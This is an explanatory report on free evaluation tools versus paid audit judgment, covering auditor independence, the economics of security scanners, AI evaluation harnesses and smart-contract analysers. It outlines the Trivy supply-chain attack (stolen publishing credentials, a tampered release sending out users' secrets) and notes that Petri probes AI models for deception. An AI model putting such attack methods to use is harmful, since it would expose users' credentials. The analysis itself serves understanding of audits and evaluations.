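# Free evaluation tools and paid audit judgment: effects on quality, gaming and independence

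## What does the tool do, and what does the auditor add?

An evaluation uses a stated method to check whether a system works as its owner claims and whether other people can safely rely on it. Software now does much of the work of evaluating computer networks, company accounts and artificial intelligence (AI) models. An evaluation tool is software that runs a fixed set of checks on a system and records the results. Many of these tools are free to download. Audit judgment is the expert work of choosing the tests, interpreting the results, weighing what nobody tested and stating a conclusion, and it is expensive. The auditee is the company or system being evaluated.

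Giving away the tool and charging for the judgment may improve evaluations, since more people can run more checks. It may also make it easier for an auditee to improve its result without improving what the tool is meant to measure, and it means the auditor is paid by the client for conclusions the client may not want to hear.

People use the word "audit" loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it and related terms more strictly for AI. Verification means confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to provide assurance, which means justified confidence for people who cannot check for themselves.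 Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an auditor takes much of the company's information on trust, and only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception. They place the best current practice in AI at level one and consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

### One evaluation, seven steps

In an invented example, a hospital group is considering an AI model that answers doctors' questions about drug interactions, and it hires an outside evaluator to test the model first. The evaluator uses a harness, a tool that sends tasks to AI models, then collects and scores their answers.

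The evaluator starts by choosing the question. "Is it safe?" is too vague to test, so the evaluator must decide which drugs and users matter, and whether a missed interaction is worse than a false warning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, puts this step first because the purpose governs every later choice. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Few tools help with this step. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 practitioners. Only 45 of the tools helped auditors work out which systems and harms to investigate.

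The evaluator next writes a test or finds an existing one. Two free harnesses, Inspect and Moonshot, include many public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The evaluator still has to read individual items to check that a benchmark fits the hospital's question, ask whether the model saw those items in training, and discard any test so easy that every strong model gets nearly full marks.

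The harness runs the test automatically. It can put thousands of questions to the model overnight and log every reply. But a person chooses the wording of the prompt, and a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Scoring is almost as automatic. The scorer, the part of the harness that decides whether an answer counts as a success, may compare the answer with a key or have a second AI model grade it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automatic grading creates pressure to test what a machine can grade rather than what the evaluator wanted to know.

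Suppose the model gets 94 percent right. Whether that is good depends on the other 6 percent, which might be minor omissions or include a lethal drug combination that the model passed as harmless. To interpret the score, the evaluator reads the failures, compares the result with what a hospital pharmacist would achieve, and considers what the benchmark left out, such as children or patients on ten drugs at once. The evaluator might conclude that pharmacists can use the model but junior doctors on night shift should not. The last step is publishing, which requires deciding who sees the result, in how much detail and after whose approval.

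The international guide does not cover interpretation. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, does include a stage for analysing and reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), but someone still has to do the analysis.

The boundary between tool and auditor falls in much the same place in older fields.

| Step | Network scan | Financial audit | Who covers it |
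|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Can an outsider reach the payroll server? | Did the recorded sales take place? | Auditor |
| Write the test | Ready-made rules for spotting known flaws | Criteria, such as a shipping date that differs from the invoice date | Tool supplies standard tests; auditor selects and adds |
| Run it | Probe every machine in range | Compare every sale with its shipping record | Tool |
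| Score it | List of suspected flaws, by severity | List of mismatched sales | Tool; auditor checks |
| Interpret the score | Which flaws are real, and do two small ones combine into a way in? | Fraud, error or harmless delay? | Auditor |
| State a conclusion | The payroll server is, or is not, exposed | The accounts are, or are not, free of material misstatement | Auditor |
| Publish it | Report to the client | Signed opinion for investors | Auditor, within the terms of the engagement |

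A scanner such as Nessus can list a flaw as minor without showing that the affected machine holds the payroll. In financial auditing, the software is often not free, since firms buy or build it, but the division of labour is the same and a regulator has written it down. The definition in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) covers specialised software that examines, sorts, filters and analyses transactions, or otherwise produces information that aids the auditor's judgment. Such software may flag dozens or even hundreds of items, and the auditor must then determine whether they indicate misstatements or weak controls. Sometimes one cause explains a whole group, as when invoices and payments differ only because exchange rates moved. If the auditor selected specific items for testing, the rules also require the auditor to decide whether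 the untested items could contain a material misstatement.

Several people who commented on the draft rules asked about cases in which software checks every transaction and flags nothing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US public companies, declined to say that this would be enough evidence. Matching invoices to shipments only compares the company's own figures with each other, so the auditor may still need to examine purchase orders and cash receipts that came from outside the company. The PCAOB says the rules apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025.

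A clean automated result is still persuasive. The code of ethics from the accounting profession's international ethics board (IESBA, 2025) lists automation bias as a threat to sound judgment. This is the tendency to favour a system's output even when one's own reasoning or other evidence casts doubt on it. A free tool can therefore make the auditor's paid work worse if the auditor checks only what the tool checks.

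### Four roles

Different parties can carry out different steps. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguishes developing an AI evaluation from conducting, interpreting and funding it. For a tool, this gives four roles: the maker, the operator who runs it, the interpreter who decides what the results mean, and the payer.

A company that assesses itself may make the tool, run it, interpret the results and fund the work, or it may take only the tool from elsewhere. In a conventional financial audit, the audit firm runs the tool and interprets the output, and the auditee pays. AI evaluation allows less usual combinations. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute makes Inspect, an AI company can run it on its own model, an outside evaluator can interpret the logs, and either the AI company or a charitable foundation can pay the evaluator. Who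 has a conflict of interest depends on who fills each role. An AI company that develops or interprets tests of its own models gains from a flattering result. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an outside evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a milder version of the same problem.

They also caution that the roles can overlap. An interpreter may need to know in detail how a test was built to understand its score, and some tests need so much adjustment to a particular model that building and running them are one job. A free tool mainly opens up the operator's role to anyone with access to the system, including the auditee before the audit and a critic after it.

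### Why the tool is free and the judgment is not

Copying an evaluation harness costs almost nothing. Once several groups offer comparable software, it is hard for any of them to charge much for it, although somebody still has to pay to write and maintain it. Judgment is harder to reuse, because an evaluator's analysis of one model's failures for one hospital has limited value for the next client, and each engagement takes new hours from people who are in short supply.

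Liability adds to the cost of an audit. Free software normally comes with a licence that disclaims any warranty, whereas an auditor who signs a conclusion may be held liable for it. The NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government agency's account of a public consultation, quotes a respondent who argued that if AI auditors could face liability for false assurance, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Tools handle such questions best, so liability may push auditors toward work that clients could have got for free.

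The auditor also puts its reputation at risk. Simunic and Stein (1986) observe in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* that investors do not see the details of an audit, so they rely on the audit firm's brand. Part of the fee therefore pays for the use of that brand.

Investors rely on the auditor's name because they have little else by which to judge the audit. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer often cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews how sellers exploit this advantage. They may provide too little, provide too much, or bill for work they never did. A car mechanic can replace a gasket when the whole cooler needs replacing, replace the cooler when a gasket would do, or replace the gasket and charge for a cooler. Similarly, an auditor can run too few tests,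 run needless ones, or bill for hours that nobody worked.

To catch a bad expert, someone usually has to know the right answer already. In one experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Buyers of audits rarely have a test case with a known answer. If an auditor finds nothing wrong, the system may be sound or the auditor may have looked in the wrong place, and the report reads the same in both cases.

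The same review discusses two protections for customers. Liability prevents the seller from providing a cheap service when the customer needed an expensive one. Verifiability lets the customer check which service the seller provided. A free tool provides some verifiability, because a client can confirm that the auditor ran the scan and can rerun it. The tool does not help the client judge whether that was the right scan.

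Unlike a car owner, who wants the car fixed, a company that hires an auditor may prefer that a problem stay hidden. The people who need to know about the problem are investors, patients or the public, who neither choose the auditor nor pay for the audit.

### Detection, reporting and a worked example

Independence is the auditor's freedom from ties that could change what the auditor tests, concludes or publishes. IESBA divides it into independence of mind and independence in appearance, and an auditor can have the first without the second. Independence of mind is the ability to reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's integrity or objectivity.

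DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, brought competence and independence into a single definition. Audit quality is the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. According to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, this is one of the two most cited definitions in the field. As a formula:

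audit quality = P(detect) × P(report, given detection)

The two parts are multiplied together, so a loss in one can cancel a gain in the other. The numbers below are invented, and each row assumes that a real problem exists.

| Invented case | P(detect) | P(report, given detection) | Quality | Missed | Found but withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Free tool, client pressure | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
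| Free tool, outsiders can rerun the test | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

In the second row, the tool finds far more problems, but the public learns about slightly fewer than before. With detection at 0.70, the tool helps only if reporting stays above about 0.51. Without the tool, nearly all unreported problems are ones nobody found, but when the tool is used and the client is demanding, the auditor knew about more than half of them.

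Simunic and Stein summarise DeAngelo's explanation of why a client would have such power over its auditor. A first audit is costly because the auditor has to learn the client's business, so competing firms bid below cost and expect to recover the loss from later fees. A client that threatens to leave is threatening those fees. The auditor's other clients give it a reason to resist, since they may leave if they learn that it concealed something. Their fees act as a "collateral bond" that is larger for larger audit firms. Simunic and Stein doubted this account because nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and because they found the link between the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague. Important clients also do not always get their way. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) reports that, among companies in potential distress, larger clients were more likely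 to receive a warning from the auditor about their survival, which the study attributes to auditors protecting their reputations.

A free tool's effect on this balance is hard to predict. If the tool makes a first audit cheap for any new auditor, the client can replace its current auditor more easily, but the current auditor also has less invested in the client and less to lose by speaking up.

That leaves two rival hypotheses. One is that free tools help auditors find more problems but weaken reporting. Auditors are paid for the part of the work that a client can most easily dispute in private, so they soften or drop findings. If so, the problems recorded in their working papers should increase faster than those in their published reports. The other is that free tools strengthen reporting, because an outsider could rerun the test and publish a finding that the auditor withheld. In that case,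 published findings should increase most where outsiders have access to the system.

The formula is too simple in two ways that matter for testing either hypothesis. It ignores false alarms, which cost the auditee money and damage the auditor's credibility. It also treats detection and reporting as separate stages, but an auditor under pressure can agree to a narrower set of tests that never produces the awkward finding. The effect of the pressure then looks like poor detection.

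The third row of the table also rests on a generous assumption, that outsiders could reproduce everything the auditor found. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to the safety of leading AI systems are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that of the 0.70 detected, outsiders could reproduce 0.50 with the free tool, and the other 0.20 came from the auditor's private access and judgment. If reporting is 0.95 for the first group and 0.50 for the second, quality is about 0.58. That is still well above 0.36, but half of what only the auditor could find goes unreported.

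## Who pays for a free evaluation tool?

A free security scanner needs constant upkeep. Its engine connects to each machine, runs the checks and records the results. The checks themselves are called detection rules, and most of them recognise a single known flaw. An engine can run for years without a rewrite, but a rule set goes out of date as soon as someone discovers a new flaw, so the owner needs people writing rules every week. Most disputes over free scanners have been about who pays those people.

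### Nessus closes its source

Renaud Deraison was 18 when he released the network scanner Nessus in 1998, with 50 checks. He recalled in Tenable's *Nessus turns 10!* that the number grew to about a thousand after he built a small scripting language in which a check took ten lines at most. He published the code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use, change and sell a program as long as they pass on its human-readable source code on the same terms. In 2003 he and two partners founded Tenable Network Security, which let him work on Nessus full time.

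In late 2004, Tenable began charging for immediate access to new rules for its Nessus scanner. According to Route Fifty's *New business model for open-source network scanner* (2005), commercial users could pay $1,200 a year per scanner to get new rules at once, or register and get them free seven days later. A third feed held only the rules that volunteers had written under the GPL. The engine stayed open source, but a security consultant who wanted to run the delayed free rules on a client's network needed Tenable's written agreement. TaoSecurity's *Nessus Registered Feed for Consultants* (2005) describes how a consultant obtained that agreement by faxing in a signed form.

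On 5 October 2005, Deraison announced that Nessus 3 would be free of charge, but users would not receive the source code or be allowed to redistribute the compiled program. Nessus 2 would stay under the GPL and get bug fixes. Tenable released the new version on 12 December, according to *Nessus 3.0* (LeClaire, 2005).

*Is Open Source Nessus Closing Its Source?* quotes Deraison's two reasons. He wrote that in six years "virtually nobody has ever contributed anything to improve the scanning engine". Other companies were also selling or renting appliances, machines with Nessus already installed, so "we have been fueling our own competition". Tenable had just rewritten much of the engine, making it about twice as fast on a local network, and he did not want rivals to present the improvement as theirs.

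Economists call this free-riding, and Tenable was the vendor that had paid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good rule set costs $1 million a year to maintain and is worth $300,000 a year to each of ten vendors. Together they gain three times what it costs. But a vendor that pays for it alone loses $700,000 a year, while each of the others gains $300,000, so each vendor waits for another to pay.

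On the security mailing lists, Dempster (2005) disputed this explanation in *Call to participate*, arguing that closing the source solved neither problem. Appliance makers shipped the compiled program anyway, so in his view Tenable could have forbidden resale in the licence and left the source open for reading. If too few people were helping, Tenable could have asked for help before closing the source. Dempster was right that resale was a licensing question, but he did not address Deraison's other worry, that rivals would build on the new engine, and hiding the code does make that harder. A public appeal also probably would not have produced enough labour. One participant in the same discussion guessed that the Nessus team had written about 95 percent of the rules, and volunteers would have had to take over much of that work for years.

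Kletnieks (2005) objected in *Call to participate* that, although he had never contributed code, he had more than once needed to read the source to find out what the scanner was really doing. This objection matters more for auditing because an auditor who relies on a scan may also need to read the source. A check that only reads a version number supports a weaker conclusion than one that tests the flaw itself.

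A free security tool could stay open source. In *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects*, Fyodor (2005) took no position on Tenable's decision, but wrote that Nmap, his free network mapper, had no plans to do the same and that he was happy with the GPL. He then asked Nmap's users to contribute code, bug reports or publicity. Nmap may have been easier to keep free because it maps networks and leaves most of the search for flaws in individual applications to tools such as Nessus.

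### The fork that needed a sponsor

A fork is a new project that starts from a copy of existing open code. Deraison thought a fork of Nessus was unlikely to succeed, because the engine was under the GPL but most of the rules were not. Anyone who forked it would have to maintain the engine and write most of the rules again.

He was nearly right. Several groups forked Nessus, but according to the German company Greenbone, only one fork, OpenVAS, stayed active. Its developers did little beyond tidying up in 2006 and 2007. Greenbone started in late 2008 to develop OpenVAS and sell appliances based on it. It and two other firms began by deleting several thousand checks whose licences were unclear or incompatible. *OpenVAS Charts Its Own Forked Course* (2008) dates version 2.0 to that December, three years after Nessus 3.

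Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) supported the development of the OpenVAS scanner and has since signed a framework contract through which federal bodies can buy Greenbone's paid appliances, according to BSI's *Open Vulnerability Assessment system (OpenVAS)*. Government support is one way around free-riding, because a government can count the benefit to all the scanner's users and does not need to win customers with it.

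Greenbone later had the same problem as Tenable. At first its public feed carried the same rules as its paid feed, 14 days late. Greenbone complained that by 2017 several companies were presenting its technology and rules as their own or selling them as a cheaper alternative, and that only a minority contributed anything or complied properly with the GPL. The company kept the engine open but began writing all the rules itself. It also dropped the delay and removed the checks for enterprise products from the free feed. Today the free feed covers common software such as Microsoft Office and Ubuntu Linux, while checks for Microsoft Exchange mail servers or Cisco network equipment require a subscription.

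### Are fresh rules always the paid product?

These two histories suggest a pattern in which the engine stays open and fresh rules are sold. Snort, a tool that watches network traffic for signs of attack, fits this pattern best. Paying subscribers received new rules immediately, and registered users got them free after 30 days. In 2015 a business paid $399 a year per sensor. Chapman (2022), in *Difference community/subscription rules*, told a user that there is also a GPL rule set for everyone. Security Onion's *Managing Rules* describes a similar choice for Suricata, another traffic monitor, between a free rule set and one with a licence fee per sensor.

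But even Snort came to offer subscribers more than earlier access to rules. Snort (2015) announced a "limited" set of rules, mostly for flaws not yet publicly known, that it had no plans to release to free users. Subscribers could run these rules but not read them. The company said it wanted to add value to the subscription, because until then the release date had been essentially the only difference.

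Tenable made a comparable change in 2008. It ended the seven-day delay on new checks for home users and required organisations to pay $1,200 a year, with exceptions for charities and education, according to Network Computing's *Tenable Changes Nessus Licensing*. Deraison (2008), in *Nessus free version cancelled, now $1200/year*, denied that the free feed was crippled, saying that every user would get each new check immediately. Fyodor pointed to Tenable's own chart of what home users would not get, which included checks for industrial control systems and for compliance with security policies.

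Semgrep, which searches program code for patterns that indicate security flaws, chose yet another split between free and paid. In December 2024 it left its engine open and kept more than 2,800 rules free, with no login (Semgrep, 2024). Companies could still check their own code and consultants could still use the rules, but vendors could no longer put them into competing products or hosted services. Semgrep also moved some output fields and experimental features into its commercial engine.

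In early 2025, a group of rival vendors responded by launching a fork, Opengrep. InfoQ's *Opengrep Forks Semgrep to Liberate Rulesets After License Change* (2025) names Jit and Orca Security among them, and The Stack's *Semgrep “rug pull” triggers fork storm* counted at least ten firms. They objected that Semgrep had put volunteers' rules behind a commercial licence and removed useful features from the open version. Martin Torp, co-founder of another scanner company, replied that most of the sponsors had never contributed a line of code. Both complaints can be true. In the invented example above, ten vendors that split the $1 million would each pay $100,000 and gain $200,000 net, but they may not organise until the company that had been paying withdraws.

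The Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) was a catalogue of known flaws, with no engine. It opened to the public in 2004 and had over 100,000 entries by the end of 2013. Commercial users needed a licence, but the project could not afford to enforce this, and many large companies took the data without a licence and gave neither money nor staff time. The project closed the database in April 2016 because of this uncompensated use.

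| Tool and date | Engine | Free rules | Paid or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nessus, late 2004 | Open | After seven days | New rules at once |
| Nessus, 2008 | Closed | At once, for home users | Use by most organisations |
| Snort, 2015 | Open | Most, after 30 days | New rules at once; a "limited" set |
| OpenVAS, from 2017 | Open | At once, for common software | Checks for enterprise products |
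| Semgrep, from December 2024 | Open | For internal use | Use in competing products |

The pattern therefore holds only in part. In all five rows the owner charges for the rules or restricts them, which makes sense because the rules need constant work. The engine usually stays open, but Tenable closed Nessus just after investing heavily in it. Selling earlier access to new rules has also been less stable than it first appears, since Tenable and Greenbone both replaced the delay with limits on who could use the rules or what the rules covered. These are well-known disputes, so we can't tell from them how often free tools end up this way, and Nmap's licence caused no comparable dispute.

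### What the free version misses

When Nessus 3 came out, LeClaire interviewed two executives who disagreed about how much the seven-day delay mattered. William Hurley of Qlusters thought most users would accept it, because Nessus was never a real-time defence. He said the same delay would make a tool like Snort "virtually useless". Alan Shimel of StillSecure, which sold a rival product, said no company's security policy would allow a week's wait after Microsoft published a critical patch.

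Some of their disagreement is arithmetic. If a company scans every T days and receives its rules d days late, the average wait between a rule's publication and the first scan that uses it is:

average wait = d + T/2

A company that scans every 30 days waits 15 days on average with the paid feed and 22 with the free one. With daily scans, the wait rises from half a day to seven and a half days. The added week is the same, but the company that scans daily loses nearly all the benefit of daily scanning. Snort watches traffic continuously, so its free users go from almost no wait to 30 days. The damage from the extra days depends on how quickly attackers move. Greenbone, which has a faster feed to sell, tells customers that the gap between disclosure and the first attack keeps shrinking. If that is right, a week's delay does more harm now than it did in 2005.

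Missing rules do more harm than late ones. A scanner eventually finds the flaw when a rule is late, but a scan with OpenVAS's free feed may never find a flaw in an Exchange server, and the owner may still conclude that the server is secure. An auditee could pass its own free scan and fail the auditor's paid one without anyone cheating. An auditor who reports a clean scan should therefore state which feed the scanner used and when it was last up to date. Greenbone publishes the free feed with "no warranty or promises for fixes or completeness", according to its documentation.

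Too little maintenance causes similar gaps. After Nessus 3 was released, people who stayed with the open Nessus 2 engine got bug fixes but not the major improvements, and OpenVAS took years to become a serious replacement.

But charging for rules can improve them. Deraison wrote in 2008 that selling subscriptions had led Tenable to test each new rule much more strictly. He also said that closing the source had improved the code. Tenable could no longer expect users to investigate crashes themselves, so it built better diagnostic tools, which helped it find a rare memory bug it had long been chasing. He was defending his own company's decision, and he admitted that an open project could have built the same tools. Still, the subscriptions paid for staff, who did more work than volunteers had.

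### When the scanner itself is compromised

A scanner often needs passwords and access keys to inspect a system thoroughly. Whoever controls the scanner can steal them.

In March 2026 attackers did this with Trivy, a popular free scanner from Aqua Security. On 19 March they used stolen credentials to publish a tampered version that sent users' secrets to a server they controlled, according to InfoQ's *Open Source Security Tool Trivy Hit by Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Trivy's maintainers confirmed the compromise. Many companies run Trivy automatically whenever they build software, so their systems could fetch and run the malicious version without anyone deciding to install it. The attackers also deleted an earlier public discussion of the problem and flooded other discussions with spam.

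Exposure to the malicious release lasted for days on some channels, although InfoQ describes the release as brief. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned people who had downloaded affected versions from Docker's software library during a window of more than three days. They might have lost cloud credentials, administrators' server login keys, and secrets from their automated build systems.

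This was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with a product the victim already trusts. Public source code gave limited protection because the attackers had taken over the accounts that publish releases, and users were not comparing each release with the source. Users can defend themselves by verifying a release's digital signature or checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) and by giving the scanner as few privileges as possible. A signature offers less protection if the attacker has also stolen the signing key.

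OODA Loop's *Aqua’s Trivy Vulnerability Scanner Hit by Supply Chain Attack* reports Aqua's statement that its commercial products were not affected. One incident cannot establish that paid scanners are safer, but it shows that maintaining a free tool includes protecting its release process, which somebody also has to fund. An auditor who runs a compromised scanner for twenty clients may expose all twenty. An attacker could also alter the tool to hide particular findings, although none of these accounts describes that happening with Trivy.

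AI evaluation tools carry some of the same risk, since most need a secret key to send questions to a company's model. If an outside evaluator is testing an unreleased model, a stolen key could give the thief access to that model.

### Who owns the AI tools?

The tools that evaluators use on AI models have several kinds of owner, and the main ones do not depend on selling fresh rules.

British taxpayers fund Inspect, the harness that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024. The institute loses no sales when an evaluation company builds a business on Inspect, so the behaviour that angered Tenable counts as success here. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors. The evaluation group METR has built its own platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. Apollo Research, another evaluator, dropped its in-house software after a three-month trial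 of Inspect because copying some of the features would have taken months. This looks healthier than what Deraison described, although the number of contributors doesn't show how much each one wrote. Inspect also depends on the government remaining willing to pay for evaluation software.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains another widely used open harness. The non-profit Transluce owns Docent, a tool for examining records of what AI agents did. In an appeal to raise $11 million for the year, Transluce wrote that it earned about 20 percent of its funding and hoped to turn that revenue into a sustainable business. It argued that donations let it put the public interest ahead of commercial incentives when the two conflict. Docent's users include Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models outside evaluators also test. If AI companies came to supply most of its earned revenue,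 Transluce would have a reason to build what they wanted, even though it is a non-profit.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to probe another for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used it to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later gave responsibility for developing Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in AI evaluation. Anthropic said this would help keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral.

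Anthropic also describes Inspect as one of Meridian's tools, and Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is a founder at Meridian. The package record for a May 2026 release, UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), still lists the institute as the author. So two important tools have close ties to one small organisation. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement who pays for Meridian's work, and a tool can depend on AI companies for money even if they don't own it.

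Promptfoo, by contrast, is now part of OpenAI, according to its project page. It is a free tool for testing AI applications and attacking them to find weaknesses, and investors had backed the company behind it. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that use AI agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, including teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest US companies. They promised to keep it open source and to continue supporting models from many providers.

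### When the evaluated company owns the tool

OpenAI now owns a tool that people use to compare its models with those of its competitors. The company could influence the results without changing scores by hand, because it chooses which tests come with the tool, which model grades the answers by default, and which bugs its staff fix first.

If a fault in the tool cut off long answers from one company's model, so that 40 correct answers out of 1,000 counted as failures, the model's score would fall by four percentage points. The tool's owner would have little reason to look for the fault if the model belonged to a competitor, but if the model were its own, its engineers would probably notice the low score and investigate within days. After a few years of such selective corrections, the tool could favour its owner even though every correction was honest.

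TinyFish, a software vendor's newsletter, argued that neutrality had been Promptfoo's real product. It noted that the default grader for attack tests already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and that OpenAI had announced no separation between the open project and its commercial platform. This is opinion from a company with its own products to sell, and the choice of grader apparently came before the purchase, so neither point is evidence that OpenAI has biased the tool, though an outsider should check both. OpenAI also has a good reason to keep the tool fair, because customers who test several companies' models could abandon it if they stopped trusting it.

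Open code makes some of that checking possible. A competitor can read the scorer, compare it with last month's version, or replace the default grader and rerun the tests. If the owner makes an unacceptable change, anyone can fork the last good version. Promptfoo and Inspect both use the MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and sell the software with few conditions. Unlike the GPL, it also lets them release improved versions without publishing the new source code. OpenAI can therefore keep Promptfoo open, as it promised, and still put the best new features only in Frontier.

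The right to fork also protects only existing code and rules, not future ones, as the OpenVAS developers learned. An AI testing tool needs frequent updates too, because new models need new connections and attacks that worked on last year's models may reveal little about this year's. Promptfoo had 23 employees at the time of the sale. A fork could start with all of their code but would have to find its own people to keep it current. Opengrep's backers organised a fork quickly because at least ten companies already had products that depended on the code. Promptfoo's many corporate users might do the same, though each could again prefer to wait for someone else to pay.

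Without waiting for a fork, an evaluator can keep a fixed copy of the tool, use a grader from a company whose models are not in the comparison, and repeat a sample of tests in a second harness with a different owner. A large gap between the two harnesses' results would give the evaluator reason to look for a fault before publishing the score, though agreement would not prove that the tests were well chosen.

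## How much can a tool find without an expert?

Smart contracts allow a direct comparison between tools and experts, because some firms give away their tools and sell audits. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, and it often controls its users' money. A thief can empty a faulty contract almost instantly, and the loss is usually permanent, so many projects pay for an audit before launch. The security firm Trail of Bits publishes a free analyser called Slither and sells audits in which its engineers use Slither and also read the code themselves.

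*What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) examines 23 of the firm's audits, which contained 246 findings. Three of the four authors worked at the firm. The engineers used automated tools in all but two of the audits, yet the reports explicitly credit a tool with only four findings, all from Slither. The true number may be higher, since an engineer can follow up a tool's output without recording it. On many of the contracts, though, the engineers ran a private version of Slither with detectors that the free version lacked.

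The study estimated how many of the 246 findings a tool could have caught. Static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, might have caught 65. Dynamic testing, which runs the code on many inputs to find any that break a stated rule, might have caught 91. Together they might have caught just over half of all findings, including 21 of the 27 that were both severe and easy to exploit.

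These estimates assume a skilled user who is willing to sort through false alarms. Dynamic testing requires someone to first write a rule, such as "no user can withdraw more than they deposited", and an engineer who can write the right rule already understands the contract's purpose. So "just over half" is the most a tool could find in expert hands, and the four credited findings are closer to what the tools of the time found by themselves. A separate team assessed 393 findings from two rival firms and arrived at 51 and 52 percent, so the limit does not seem specific to Trail of Bits.

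The method favours people in one respect, because it starts from a list that people mostly wrote. If the engineers overlooked a flaw that a tool would have caught, it isn't among the 246 on the list. Groce and colleagues suspect that such flaws exist.

### Thefts and planted faults

In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (2023), Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five automated tools on contracts exploited in 127 attacks, which caused $2.3 billion in losses. Only 32 of the attacks used a type of flaw that any of the tools was built to detect. The tools flagged 11 of those, which accounted for about $150 million of the losses.

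All 11 were reentrancy flaws, in which a contract pays out before updating its own records, so the attacker's program can call back and withdraw the same money again. Reentrancy leaves a recognisable pattern in the code. However, the most common cause of attacks, with 42 cases, was missing checks or logic. An analyser has trouble detecting that a rule is missing unless somebody has specified the rule.

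This result probably understates what the tools do in practice. A developer who ran Slither before launch could fix whatever it found, making the contract less likely to appear in a list of thefts. But a warning saves money only if someone acts on it, and besides its 11 hits, Slither produced 69 other reentrancy reports on these contracts. Chaliasos and colleagues did not check such reports by hand, but argued that most were wrong or harmless because any real flaw in contracts holding millions of dollars would have attracted attackers.

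A third approach is to plant the faults, so that the tester knows in advance what the tools should find. The UK Government Digital Service did this for web accessibility, which means making sites usable by people with disabilities. It built a page with 143 deliberate barriers and ran ten automated checkers on it, nearly all of them free. According to *What we found when we tested tools on the world’s least-accessible webpage* (2017), the best checker found 37 percent of the barriers, or 41 percent if prompts to check something by hand are counted. A popular checker from Google found 17 percent. All ten together missed 42 barriers, including links that differed from the surrounding text only in colour.

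Readers who worked in the field disputed the test. One pointed out that no real page looks like the test page. Another said that the scores overstated how well the tools perform, because the page left out the components that cause most serious problems in practice, such as date pickers and custom-built form controls. The second objection is more worrying because a team that believed the published figures would trust its checker too much.

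An accessibility specialist tries to do what a user would do. *Websites need to be accessible to be inclusive* (2022) gives the examples of reporting a missed bin collection with a screen reader and booking a journey without a mouse. But a specialist can try only a few pages. The manual audit of GOV.UK, the British government's main website, covered a representative sample. *How we made GOV.UK more accessible* (2020) describes how the team then built a tool to search every page for particular problems that the expert had identified.

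### Why a raw list of findings is hard to use

A tool can flag something harmless (a false positive) or miss a real fault (a false negative). Tool makers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. One detector in *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026) caught every contract that had either of two kinds of flaw, but only because it flagged most contracts, and 78 percent of its alarms were false positives.

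In *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026) measured the false positives and false negatives of six analysers on 653 real contracts, of which 275 were safe and 378 had one of three well-known flaws. A selection of their results shows how much the error rates depend on the flaw.

| Analyser | Flaw | Real flaws missed | Safe contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
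| Slither | Reentrancy | 1.1% | 17.8% |
| Confuzzius | Reentrancy | 2.1% | 8.9% |
| Slither | Outsiders can destroy the contract | 49.1% | 25.8% |
| Osiris | Arithmetic overflow | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| Mythril | Arithmetic overflow | 88.9% | 0.0% |

Slither's usefulness depends on how common the flaw is, even though its first row looks excellent. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 contracts have a reentrancy flaw. At these error rates, Slither would flag 19 or 20 of them, along with about 174 of the 980 safe contracts. Only about one warning in ten would be real, and somebody would have to read all of the roughly 194 warnings to find out which.

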